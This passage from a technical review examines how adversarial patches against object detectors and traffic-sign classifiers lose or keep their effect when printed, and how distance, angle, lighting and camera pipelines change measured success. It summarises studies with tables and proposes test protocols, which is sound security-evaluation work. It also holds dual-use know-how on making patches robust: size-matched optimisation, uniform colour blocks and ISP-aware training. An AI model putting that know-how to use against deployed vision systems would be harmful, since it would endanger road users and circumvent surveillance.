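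Even when pasted digitally, the patches affected the detector differently on the two sets of images. On the aircraft images, average recall fell from 0.62 to 0.01, so the detector missed nearly all the cars. On the drone images, recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector still found the vehicle almost as often, but precision collapsed because the patch caused so many false detections.

For the physical test, the researchers fixed patches to a Jeep in the Californian desert or laid them on the ground along its route. The main prints were 4 feet (1.2 metres) square, and a drone filmed from up to 400 feet. The researchers found no frame in which a patch worked as intended, with any of the detectors, patch sizes or papers they tried.

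They then ran several checks that resemble parts of the paired test. When they photographed the printed patches close up with a phone, the detector reported many false objects, so printing had not destroyed the patterns. A patch pasted digitally into a desert image also worked, so the new background was not the problem either. In a phone picture of the whole Jeep with several patches attached, the patches had no visible effect. The most likely remaining causes were size and lighting.

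Hartnett and colleagues think size was the main cause. One patch measured 160 pixels across in satellite images where each pixel covered 30 cm of ground, so at that scale it would have been 48 metres wide. The print was about 40 times smaller. In a digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. They had optimised almost all their patches at a fixed size, without the random transformations of EOT. Varying the size of one patch between half and double did not help, but a print 40 times smaller is far outside that range.

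They conclude that the real-world threat from adversarial examples may be overstated. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that patches optimised at the wrong size fail from overhead. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, had already shown that printed patches could work from above. They photographed the planned attack sites from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. They then optimised the patches on those photographs at roughly their real size, with random changes in scale, rotation, brightness, contrast and noise. The printed patches reduced the detector's score for the presence of a car to between 20% and 75% of its normal level, depending on the car, placement and conditions.

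The two studies also differed in detector, camera height and the aim of the attack, so matching the size may not explain the whole difference. Du and colleagues printed no control patches. In their digital tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered the score by 29% in one location and 51% in the other, so simply covering the roof may account for part of the physical effect.

### The best placement changes

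Woo and Lee's results on roof and ground patches draw on these recordings. Their table of physical results cites Du and colleagues, and its values and frame totals exactly match those in the earlier study. Their digital results are new, so the pasted patches in their comparison may have differed from the printed ones.

Du and colleagues' results are a better basis for comparison because they printed patches that they had also tested digitally. In the digital test on the street scene, strips on the ground around the car lowered the score by 81% on average and a roof patch by 71%. The order reversed with printed patches on parked cars in sunlight, where the roof patch was stronger on both cars.

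Woo and Lee suggest that a ground patch's effect depends on its exact position relative to the car, which small placement errors and changes of viewpoint can alter, while a roof patch moves with the car. Width may also have mattered. The strips were 20 cm wide and the roof patch 84 cm, so a camera 40 metres up would have recorded much less detail across a strip. Neither study tested these explanations separately.

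The ranking also depends on the measure of digital success. In Woo and Lee's digital test, the ground patch lowered confidence more, but the roof patch reduced mean average precision slightly further, to 5.98% compared with 7.46% for the ground patch. By that measure, the roof patch did better in both settings.

For digital tests, both studies use the average objectness reduction rate (AORR), which is the average of (s − ŝ) / s, the relative fall in the detector's score from s without the patch to ŝ with it. For physical tests, they use another measure:

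Objectness score ratio (OSR) = average of ŝ over frames with the patch / average of s over frames without it

AORR measures how much of the score a patch removes and OSR measures how much remains, so a strong patch has a high AORR and a low OSR. Subtracting one from the other therefore makes no sense. Using 1 − OSR puts both in the same direction, but AORR averages the individual percentage reductions, while OSR compares the average scores before and after. Suppose a patch lowers one score from 1.0 to 0.8 and another from 0.5 to 0.1. The reductions are 20% and 80%, so AORR is 50%. The average score falls from 0.75 to 0.45, so OSR is 0.6 and 1 − OSR is 40%, which is 10 points below the AORR for the same scores.

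AORR and OSR are also measured on different samples. AORR covers every car the detector found in a set of test images, while each OSR value covers one car filmed in separate recordings with and without the patch. Subtracting 1 − OSR from AORR would therefore mix the effect of printing with differences between cars and recordings.

Du and colleagues also define a normalised detection rate, which is the share of frames with the patch in which the car's score reaches a chosen threshold, divided by the same share for frames without the patch. It does not require matched frames, so a tester could calculate it for both pasted and printed patches on the same car.

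### When printed patches keep their effect

Some printed patches work well indoors. Schack and colleagues tested a second type of patch, which has to overlap the object it is meant to hide. A printed patch 7 cm square lowered the detection confidence for a cup from 0.78 to 0 and for a bottle from 0.67 to 0. A tennis racket needed an 11 cm patch, which lowered the confidence from 0.92 to 0.13. The patches faced the camera in ordinary light. They also covered part of each object, and there was no control patch, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the pattern.

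In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say that their patches keep high success rates after printing and in real scenes. They support this with pictures of selected detections but give no physical success rate, so readers can't calculate the digital-to-physical gap from their results.

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) provide a clearer counter-example in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* by including the printer and camera in the optimisation. They repeated Kurakin and colleagues' print-and-photograph test with six images, a colour laser printer and a hand-held phone, making small changes to whole images instead of adding patches. At each optimisation step, they printed the altered images, photographed them and measured the classifier's error on the photographs.

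Nobody can calculate exactly how a change in the file affects the photograph, so Xu and colleagues assumed that brightening a pixel in the file also brightens the matching pixel in the photograph. This gave them the direction in which to change each pixel, which was all their attacks needed. The table shows how many of the six images the classifier still labelled correctly after twelve optimisation steps, for several limits ε on the change to each pixel. Without an attack, the classifier labelled five of the six correctly, both as files and as photographs.

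| ε (out of 255) | Ordinary attack, file | Ordinary attack, photograph | Printer in the loop, file | Printer in the loop, photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The ordinary attack fooled the classifier on every digital file but lost much of its effect in photographs. The attack optimised through the printer reversed this usual gap and worked better in photographs than on files, so a digital test would have badly underestimated it.

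The photographs still did not raise the classifier's error as much as the ordinary attack did on digital files. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because small cropping errors misalign the photograph's pixels with those in the file, and because printing and capture narrow the range of pixel values. They tested flat paper with the same printer and phone they had used for the optimisation, so the result does not show that the images would work with another printer or outdoors.

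## Testing across distance, angle and light

A printed patch that fools a model from one camera position may fail from another a few steps away. To find out where it works, testers run a sweep, a planned series of captures in which they change distance, angle or light in increments. In a stationary sweep, the camera stays still for each capture, so testers can photograph the clean object and the attacked one from the same place.

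### Planning the sweep

The ranges of distance, angle and light to test depend on the intended use. A stop-sign test that goes no farther than 5 metres leaves out the distances from which a car at 30 mph could still stop in time. A ceiling camera in a shop looks down on people from a few metres away, so its test needs short distances and steep vertical angles.

The tester then fixes the grid before seeing any results. An object's size in the image halves each time the distance doubles, so distances of 5, 7, 10, 14, 20 and 28 metres cover the change in size more evenly than steps of equal length. The grid should also go beyond the conditions simulated while making the patch, because a sweep that stays within them tests only what the attacker prepared for. Wang and colleagues' survey of physical attacks lists widely used ranges for these simulations, including rotation by up to 15 degrees either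 way and scaling between 0.25 and 1.25 times the original size.

At every grid point, the tester photographs the clean object, the object with the patch, and the object with a control patch in quick succession, so that the light changes little. A meter at the object's surface measures the light in lux, the unit for how much light falls on an area. The paper should report the counts for every grid point, including those where the model failed on the clean object.

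Testing every combination of distance, angle and light takes a lot of work. Six distances, five angles, three light levels and three versions of the object make 270 set-ups before any repeats, which probably explains why most published sweeps are small.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, used a much denser grid of camera positions to test a printed border meant to disrupt a number-plate reader. They photographed the plate from 5 to 50 feet away, and from 20 feet left of centre to 20 feet right, in steps of 5 feet. They used all 90 positions in full sunlight, at dusk, at night under dim street lighting, and at night with the camera's flash. In sunlight, they also used a drone to cover 70 combinations of distance and height.

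The researchers took 358 photographs on the ground grid without a border. The plate reader often failed to find the plate even without the border, so they report the percentage fall in correct readings instead of the share of failed readings.

They also had enough camera positions to test statistically whether performance depended on where the camera stood. They used distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0 only if two quantities are independent. Because a limited sample rarely gives exactly 0 even when the quantities are independent, they shuffled the camera positions 10,000 times and recalculated the correlation each time to see how large a value chance alone would produce. On a grid of nine cells, the same test could detect only a very strong effect.

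### How many pixels the patch fills

The width of a flat object in the image is approximately

width in pixels = f × W × cos θ / d

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, W is the object's real width, d is its distance and θ is the angle away from a head-on view. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 0.76 metres wide spans 76 pixels at 10 metres and about 25 at 30 metres.

| Distance | Head-on | At 30° | At 60° | Width of sign covered by one pixel, head-on |
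|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 152 pixels | 132 | 76 | 0.5 cm |
| 10 m | 76 | 66 | 38 | 1 cm |
| 20 m | 38 | 33 | 19 | 2 cm |
| 30 m | 25 | 22 | 13 | 3 cm |

The camera needs at least two pixels to show a dark stripe next to a light one. Each pixel covers 1 cm at 10 metres and 3 cm at 30 metres, so stripes narrower than that blend into a single colour. At 30 metres, a 20 cm square patch printed from a 300 × 300 pixel file fills about 44 pixels of the photograph, each of which averages roughly 2,000 pixels of the file. The patch loses its fine texture and keeps only broad blocks of colour.

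*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* describes the same mixing of colours whenever software resizes a patch, so the loss continues after capture if the photograph is shrunk to fit the model's input. To counter this, the researchers optimised patches made of larger regions of uniform colour.

A patch viewed from the side looks narrower, but its height is almost unchanged. At 60 degrees from head-on, it looks half as wide, so vertical stripes blur as they would at twice the distance, while horizontal stripes stay as sharp as before. A patch may therefore work better at an angle if its pattern varies mostly from top to bottom.

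Pixel width also helps in comparing sweeps that use objects of different sizes. The A4 prints in *The Outline of Deception* were at most 21 cm wide if upright, and the researchers photographed them from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. A 76 cm stop sign would appear about as wide in the image at 1.8 to 5.4 metres. The success rate fell with distance even over this short range, while changing the angle by 15 degrees either way made little difference.

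### Fifteen positions around a stop sign

The stationary stage of Eykholt and colleagues remains a common reference point. They kept the camera at a roughly constant height and used fifteen combinations of distance and angle:

| Distance | Angles |
|---|---|
| 5 feet (1.5 m) | 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° |
| 10 feet (3 m) | 0°, 15°, 30° |
| 15 feet (4.6 m) | 0°, 15° |
| 20 feet (6.1 m) | 0°, 15° |
| 25, 30 and 40 feet (7.6, 9.1 and 12.2 m) | 0° only |

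More than half the positions are within 10 feet of the sign, and angles of 45 and 60 degrees appear only at 5 feet. This partly matches ordinary driving, because a driver on a straight road sees a roadside sign at a large angle only when close to it. But on a bend, a driver can see a sign at a large angle from far away, when the patch looks small and narrow, and the grid has no such position.

The tests covered three kinds of attack: a "subtle" poster that covered the whole sign with a faintly altered print, graffiti stickers that spelled out "LOVE" and "HATE", and black and white stickers that resembled abstract art. One classifier was trained on US road signs and the other on German road signs, with US stop signs substituted for the German ones. The table shows successes by distance, calculated with the paired formula.

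| Attack | Classifier | 5 feet | 10 feet | 15–40 feet | Attacker's label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster, stop sign | US | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 100% | 100% |
| Poster, right-turn sign | US | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 6 of 7 | 73.3% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers, stop sign | US | 1 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Black and white stickers, stop sign | US | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 100% | 100% |
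| Black and white stickers, stop sign | German | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 6 of 7 | 80% | 86.7% |

The graffiti stickers did worst at close range. They failed head-on at 5 feet but worked at every position 15 feet or more away, including the two at a 15-degree angle. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between regions of the sign may have weakened this attack, but they don't discuss how its success varied with distance. With the German classifier, the black and white stickers worked in all seven head-on photographs but failed in three of the eight taken at an angle.

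These patterns are only suggestive because each position has only one result. The researchers also did not control the light, which varied from indoor to outdoor. If the photographs at 5 feet were taken in different light from the others, light could explain some of the apparent effect of distance.

### Cropping by hand

Eykholt and colleagues cropped the photographs by hand to match the clean images used to make the attack. They later used pseudo-random crops to test the black and white stickers on both classifiers.

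| Classifier | Attacker's label, hand crop | Attacker's label, random crop | Any wrong label, hand crop | Any wrong label, random crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 100% | 70% | 100% | 90% |
| German | 80% | 60% | 87% | 100% |

A different crop shifts and resizes the stickers in the classifier's input. The targeted success rate fell by 30 percentage points on one classifier and 20 on the other, so part of the original success depended on careful alignment.

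The German classifier gave a larger share of wrong labels when the photographs were cropped randomly. The stickers may have become better at causing errors in general, or the classifier may have struggled with badly cropped signs, with or without stickers. Randomly cropped photographs of the clean sign would distinguish these explanations, but the paper gives no results for them. Any test of a classifier across distance, angle and light should put the clean and attacked photographs through the same automatic cropping that the real system would use.

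### Later sweeps

Some recent papers still use small test grids. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a study of a defence, used a Speed Limit 35 sign with two printed bars stuck on it, photographed from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. Four undefended classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. Those cases come from only four photographs, so one unusually bright or blurred photograph could change a quarter of the results.

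*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an appearing attack over a much longer range. The attack is a 60 cm square poster meant to make a detector report a traffic sign that is not there. The researchers filmed it from 30 metres down to 0 at several angles and measured the share of frames in which the detector reported the sign. The table gives their results for a fake stop sign, seen head-on on a sunny day. They made the poster using YOLO v5, so the other columns show transfer attacks.

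| Distance | YOLO v5 | YOLO v4 | YOLO v11 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5–10 m | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 80% | 93% | 95% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 99% | 44% | 87% | 100% |
| 20–25 m | 97% | 32% | 41% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 81% | 17% | 62% | 100% |
| Average | 92% | 64% | 81% | 100% |

The four detectors give almost the same results within 10 metres, so a test that stopped there would have missed the differences between them. Ma and colleagues suggest that YOLO v4 may be poor at detecting small objects. Filming a real stop sign of the same size over the same distances would test this. If YOLO v4 also missed most real signs at 25 to 30 metres, the 17% would reflect the detector's limits more than a weakness of the poster.

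Hiding attacks need the same comparison because distance weakens both the patch and the detector. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, the researchers filmed six cardboard cut-outs of people from 2 to 9 metres, up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above and below. They compared the patches with a black screen and a random pattern. As the camera moved away, the detector's score fell even without an optimised patch, and the effect of the optimised patches tended to shrink. But the results had large spikes at some distances, and the patches sometimes kept their effect at extreme angles. A tester who sampled only two or three distances could mistake a spike for a trend.

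### Why an average depends on the grid

Ma and colleagues' 64% average for YOLO v4 gives equal weight to six distance bands. Testing only up to 15 metres would have given an average of 98%, while testing only from 15 to 30 metres would have given 31%.

| Bands included | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 m | (100 + 100 + 93) / 3 | 98% |
| 15–30 m | (44 + 32 + 17) / 3 | 31% |
| 0–30 m | (100 + 100 + 93 + 44 + 32 + 17) / 6 | 64% |

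The choice of angles has a similar effect. Eykholt and colleagues' graffiti stickers had a success rate of 67% because a third of the positions were at 5 feet, where the attack worked in one of five attempts. Averaging the success rates at the seven distances gives 84% for the same photographs.

Even on a fixed grid of distances and angles, the overall success rate depends on how many photographs are in each cell. *AdvScene* reports a physical success rate of 45.3% across all matched observations, but the plain average of the rates for its eight combinations of distance and angle is 39.3%. Those eight rates range from 0.2% to 66.9%. Both extremes come from views at 45 degrees or more, the lowest within 1 metre and the highest at 1 to 3 metres, so averaging over distance at those angles would hide the difference.

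The correct weighting depends on the use. For a car approaching a sign at constant speed, equal weight for equal stretches of road is reasonable, since the camera records about the same number of frames in each. For a fixed surveillance camera, the weights need to reflect where people walk. If a paper reports every cell, readers can apply the weights that suit their case.

### Light

Testers vary light less often than distance or angle, and seldom describe it well. *The Outline of Deception* describes it only as "daylight conditions". Ma and colleagues give approximate readings of 18,000 lux on a sunny day, 7,000 lux under cloud and 80 lux at night. Their success rate with a fake stop sign fell from 85.4% in sun to 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night, while the rate with a fake speed-limit sign stayed between 96.6% and 98.8%. Their headline rate of 83.3% combines both signs and all three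 conditions, so readers can't tell from it that the stop sign did much worse at night.

The losses at night were largest at long range. A tester who varied distance only by day and light only at close range would have missed much of this effect. The test grid therefore has to include light, with at least a few distances repeated at each light level.

Lux measures only intensity, but the three conditions also differed in other ways. Direct sun comes from one side and casts sharp shadows, cloud spreads the light evenly, and artificial light at night usually has a different colour. Indoors, a tester can vary these factors one at a time by dimming a lamp, moving it, putting a coloured filter over it or blocking part of its beam. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* describes tests in a laboratory with controlled lighting. Controlling the light makes the comparison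 between patches fairer, but the results don't show how the patches would perform in other light.

Colour seems to matter most for patches with muted patterns. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) tested posters laid on the road to make a detector report objects that were not there. Success depended heavily on lighting, errors in printed colour and reflections, especially for a poster designed to resemble the road surface. A more vivid design was less affected. The researchers didn't test in rain or at night, when they expected both designs to perform poorly.

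A shadow can cover half a patch, darkening that part and adding an edge that was absent during optimisation. Varying the overall brightness during optimisation does not make a patch robust to this. The tester should photograph the clean object under the same shadow, because the shadow alone may cause an error.

Glare depends on the angles between the light, the print and the camera, so it can affect one cell of a test grid but not the next. Outdoors, the tester should record the sun's height and direction along with the lux reading. Severe glare is hard to reproduce. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) instead describes simulated tests, including an altered stop sign in severe sun glare and another in dense fog with the sun 10 degrees above the horizon.

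Headlights add another difficulty at night because road signs and number plates are retroreflective. They send light back towards its source, while a paper print scatters it. A sticker that matches the sign by day may therefore look dark against it in a headlight beam. Kalidasu and Ganapathy included the flash photographs for this reason and expected their printed border to fail in them. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), a study of infrared displays placed in front of traffic signs, used a stand with two LED car headlights, aligned as on an average compact car.

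"Night" is too vague a description of such a test. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) cites a vehicle regulation that limits headlight illumination to about 22 lux at a distance of 9 metres and a height of 2 metres, the usual height of traffic signs. That is little more than a quarter of the 80 lux in Ma and colleagues' night test, but on an unlit road headlights could provide almost all the light that reaches the sign.

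## How the camera changes the result

Two cameras pointed at the same patch record different pictures, because the hardware and software between the lens and the model alter the patch's brightness, colours and edges differently in each camera.

Researchers have seldom tested these steps one at a time on printed patches. *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 security papers and placed only five at the stage that includes the image signal processor (ISP). Much of what follows about single steps therefore relies on how each step works rather than on measured success rates.

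### From the lens to the model

The lens spreads each point of light over a small area of the sensor. This blur removes fine detail from a patch first, as does blur from poor focus or movement. Lens blur also varies across the picture, so a patch may look sharper in the centre than in a corner.

The sensor then converts light into numbers. Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021), in *All You Need is RAW*, write the value of one raw pixel as

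raw value = b + n_q + κ × min(e_s, n_d + n_I + e)

where e is the number of electrons produced by light from the scene and e_s is the most the pixel can hold. The terms n_d and n_I are electrons that appear even without light, κ is the gain, b is the value for black, and n_q is the error from rounding.

The minimum in the formula accounts for overexposure, which can destroy a pattern. Suppose a pixel can hold at most 10,000 electrons, and the white and light grey parts of a patch would produce 16,000 and 12,000. Both record as 10,000, so the contrast between them is lost. Halving the exposure time gives 8,000 and 6,000, which restores the pattern. With automatic exposure, a large white patch can make the camera darken the whole picture, including the object. This darkening could help a hiding attack regardless of the pattern, so the control patch should be about as bright as the real one.

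Noise matters most in dim light, when each pixel collects fewer electrons. The random variation in that count is roughly its square root, which is 10% of the count for 100 electrons and 1% for 10,000. A pattern with 5% contrast would be hard to make out from single pixels at 100 electrons and easy at 10,000.

Most sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, through a mosaic of red, green and blue filters. Demosaicing estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels. Fine stripes can make this estimate wrong and produce colours that were never on the print, which may spoil the attack or cause a new error. The image signal processor (ISP) then applies further steps, in an order that varies between manufacturers.

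| Step | How it can weaken a patch | How it can strengthen a patch |
|---|---|---|
| White balance (removes the tint of the light) | Shifts colours, especially if a vivid patch fills much of the picture | Brings colours under a tinted lamp closer to those in the file |
| Noise reduction (smooths small variations) | Erases faint texture | Removes noise that obscured larger shapes |
| Sharpening (raises contrast at edges) | Adds outlines that the pattern did not have | Restores edges lost to blur |
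| Tone mapping (fits a wide range of brightness into the file) | Flattens contrast in bright areas | Brings out a pattern in shadow |
| Compression (discards detail to save space) | Removes fine detail | Adds errors that may disturb the model further |
| Resizing (fits the picture to the model's input) | Blends fine detail into an average | Creates false patterns if the software skips pixels instead of averaging them |

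### Four ISPs and two lenses

Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, showed early on that an attack can depend on the ISP. They displayed photographs on a monitor, captured them with one industrial camera, and added a faint change to the raw data. They then processed the result with two hardware ISPs, the Movidius Myriad 2 and the ARM Mali-C71, and two simple software pipelines. One software pipeline only demosaiced the image, and the other also smoothed it. The classifier was a ResNet-101 trained further on images from the ISPs.

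Each row below shows an attack made for one ISP and tested on all four. When an attack is tested on the ISP it was made for, the figure counts only the label the attacker chose. The other figures count any wrong label.

| Attack made for | Myriad 2 | Mali-C71 | Demosaicing and smoothing | Demosaicing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 28.4% | 31.3% | 39.7% |
| Mali-C71 | 34.3% | 94.4% | 14.5% | 18.7% |
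| Demosaicing and smoothing | 29.8% | 18.9% | 97.3% | 94.3% |
| Demosaicing only | 25.2% | 23.3% | 40.4% | 98.2% |

Most attacks lost well over half their success on another ISP, even though the rule for counting success was looser there. The exception was attacks made for the smoothing pipeline, which nearly always worked without smoothing, probably because a change that survives smoothing doesn't depend on it. Smoothing can erase changes made without it, and attacks made that way worked only 40.4% of the time once it was added.

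Phan and colleagues also designed attacks to fool one ISP without affecting the others. These still succeeded on the intended ISP in 92.2% to 98.2% of cases, and caused errors on the others in at most 4.8%. In a separate test, they photographed altered images on the monitor, keeping the Mali-C71 but changing the lens. About 90% of these attacks worked through the intended lens and fewer than 10% through the other.

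In the ISP tests, the researchers added the change after capture, so these were not physical tests of a patch. The changes were also faint, and some were designed to exploit differences between ISPs. The results show how much two cameras can differ in the worst case, but they are a poor guide to how much effectiveness a bold printed patch would lose.

### One scene, six cameras

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) come closer to answering that in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*. They photographed one person carrying a printed patch and another standing nearby without one, using a Sony α7R4, a Canon DS126231, an iPhone 15, a Redmi K20, a Huawei P50 and a Samsung S22. They then ran the same YOLOv5 detector on every picture. Each camera took five photographs in each of four sessions, so each rate below comes from 20 photographs.

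| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvPatch (2019) | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 17.5% |
| T-SEA (2023) | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| New patch, no simulated ISP | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% | 70.0% |
| New patch, random ISP settings | 75% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 50% | 68.3% |
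| New patch, full method | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% | 95.8% |

AdvPatch, an older published patch, hid the person in seven of 20 photographs from the Canon and none from the iPhone. A researcher with only the iPhone would have reported that the patch doesn't work. Smaller differences in the table mean little, since the difference between 10% and 20% is two photographs.

The full method optimises the patch against a simulated ISP whose settings keep changing to counter it. This patch worked on at least 90% of the photographs from every camera. Varying the ISP settings at random, which resembles the usual expectation over transformation, brought no such gain. The random version had a slightly lower average success rate than the version without a simulated ISP and the same 30-point spread between cameras, although Wei and colleagues describe it as better.

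Single photographs can mislead about how well a patch works on a given camera. In the example photographs of the patch made without a simulated ISP, the detector's confidence score for the person was as high as 0.92 on the Redmi and below 0.25 on the iPhone. Over all 20 photographs, though, that patch succeeded more often on the Redmi.

Wei and colleagues also argue that ISPs inherently weaken attacks. They cite Zhang and colleagues, who pass altered images back through an ISP as a defence, but that method targets faint changes to image files. Wei and colleagues' own digital test of patches suggests the opposite. They tested nine patches, including random noise, under four simulated ISP settings, and success was higher with the ISP than without it in 35 of the 36 comparisons.

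Part of this rise occurs even without an optimised pattern. Under one setting, success rose from 7.3% to 14.9% for random noise and from 19.7% to 38.3% for AdvPatch. AdvPatch's advantage over noise grew from 12.4 to 23.4 percentage points, so that setting also seems to have made the pattern itself more effective.

JPEG compression had a similar effect on the physical photographs. It raised average success from 70.0% to 90.8% for the patch made without a simulated ISP, and from 68.3% to 89.2% for the one made with random settings, but lowered it slightly for the full method, from 95.8% to 93.3%. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, however, compression destroyed many of the faint full-image changes. Compression can help or harm an attack depending on the pattern, so testers have to measure its effect.

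The difference between the digital and physical rates in this study does not measure the digital-to-physical gap, because the two tests seem to have used different confidence thresholds. The digital test counted boxes with a confidence as low as 0.001, while the description of the photographs suggests a threshold of 0.25, at which a person is easier to hide.

### How much cameras differ without an attack

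Photographs from different cameras can get different labels even when no adversarial patch is present. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) mounted five phones in front of a screen in a dark room and photographed ordinary pictures of bottles and bags. The same MobileNetV2 classifier labelled every photograph.

The classifier's accuracy was similar on all five phones, between 59% and 64%. But for 14% to 17% of the pictures, it was right on at least one phone and wrong on at least one other. Cidon and colleagues call this share "instability". It was much lower between photographs from the same phone, although two shots taken moments apart on a Samsung, without touching the phone, could still get different labels.

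They then processed raw photographs from two of the phones in several ways:

| What changed | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | 54.0% to 54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 53.9% to 55.2% | 9.66% |
| Raw conversion (Photoshop or ImageMagick) | 49.96% and 54.75% | 14.11% |

An average success rate can hide disagreement between cameras. A patch that succeeds in half the scenes on each of two cameras may succeed in the same scenes on both or in opposite ones. Testers can report the share of scenes in which the patch works on at least one camera and fails on at least one other. They can also take repeated shots with a single camera and report the share of scenes in which the patch works in some shots and fails in others.

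Biton and colleagues photographed an unchanged scene repeatedly and found that cameras also differ in how much their images vary from shot to shot. The largest change in any pixel, out of 255, was 33 to 78 on an iPhone 16, 45 to 87 on a stereo camera and 88 to 125 on a dash camera. This comparison didn't measure attack success, so it doesn't show which camera was easiest to attack.

### Cameras in cars

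Many tests of attacks on vehicles use cameras that no manufacturer would build into a car. Among studies with real cameras, Kühr and colleagues list 13 that used phones and eight that used professional or semi-professional cameras; one study used both. The sensor area is about 32 mm² in an iPhone 8 Plus and 332 mm² in one of the Canon cameras. A larger sensor usually collects more light and so produces less noise.

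Car cameras often have different colour filters too. The common Bayer mosaic has one red, one blue and two green pixels in each group of four. Some automotive sensors replace the green pixels with clear ones, which respond to all colours, and others have one red pixel and three clear ones. The last type can distinguish blue from green only by brightness, so a patch that relies on the contrast between those colours might work on a phone and fail in a car. None of the attack or defence papers that Kühr and colleagues reviewed considered the colour filter.

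Many automotive sensors also have high dynamic range (HDR), which keeps detail in very bright and very dark areas at once. They combine several light-sensitive elements per pixel or several exposures. Some processing takes place on the sensor chip. The ISP that follows can be tuned for computer vision, whereas a phone's is tuned to make attractive pictures.

Kühr and colleagues show that a camera's HDR setting can determine whether an attack works. They aimed a laser rangefinder at a camera from just below a stop sign 10 metres away. With HDR off, the detector missed the sign. With HDR on, it found the sign with a score of 0.99, almost the same as without the laser. This was a single demonstration, and of a blinding attack rather than a patch, but the scene, camera and detector were the same in both pictures.

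### Separating the camera from the model

To find out whether a result comes from the camera or the model, a tester needs a still scene with constant light. Each camera photographs the object from one position, several times each with no patch, a control patch and the real patch. The object should cover about the same number of pixels in every camera's pictures, or differences in resolution will distort the comparison. One model then processes all the pictures with the same weights, threshold and resizing method.

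| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| Several cameras on automatic settings | Scene and model | The camera as a whole |
| One camera on automatic and locked settings | Camera, scene and model | Automatic exposure, focus and white balance |
| One raw file converted by several pipelines | Lens, sensor, exposure and model | Image processing |
| Raw files from several cameras, converted by one pipeline | Processing, scene and model | Lens and sensor |
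| The same finished pictures given to several models | Everything up to the model | The model |

Suppose a patch succeeds in 70% of pictures from camera A and 40% from camera B on automatic settings. With locked settings the rates are 60% and 45%, and when the same pipeline converts both cameras' raw files they are 50% and 48%. The difference shrinks from 30 points to 15 and then to 2, so automatic settings and image processing account for nearly all of it. The tester should also check how the model does on pictures without the patch. If it already does worse on camera B's, its training pictures may have looked more like camera A's.

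Cidon and colleagues note that a phone's raw photographs may already have passed through part of the image signal processor (ISP). Kühr and colleagues offer an alternative, a test camera built from a Raspberry Pi for about $70. It saves a raw and a finished version of the same exposure, although the raw version still includes processing on the sensor chip.

To let others repeat the test, a paper should give:

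- the camera model, software version, lens, aperture and focus setting, and the sensor's colour filter if known;
- exposure time, gain and white balance, and whether each was locked or automatic;
- whether HDR, noise reduction, sharpening and stabilisation were on;
- whether the pictures were stills or video frames, with their resolution, file format and compression quality;
- every crop, conversion and resize between the saved file and the model.

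A phone's model name alone may not identify its image signal processor (ISP). Cidon and colleagues mention that phones sold under the same name have reportedly contained different ISPs.

### Results from one camera

A success rate measured with one camera applies only to that combination of patch, camera and model. An attack that fails through one camera, as AdvPatch did on the iPhone, may still succeed through another. Even a white-box attack on the model becomes a kind of transfer attack when the camera changes.

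Recent papers still test with only one phone. *STROKE* (2026), which tests small occlusions meant to fool a classifier, reports 99% success digitally and 46% in preliminary physical tests with a Pixel 7 held 20 cm away without tilt. Results from one phone cannot show how much of that 53-point drop is due to the camera.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* includes a physical test of 540 frames shot on an iPhone 16 Pro. The patch became less effective as the light grew brighter. But a phone on automatic settings also changes its exposure and noise reduction with the light, so the trend might differ on another camera. Repeating the test at a few light levels, with locked settings and a second camera, would check this.

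## Tests from a moving vehicle

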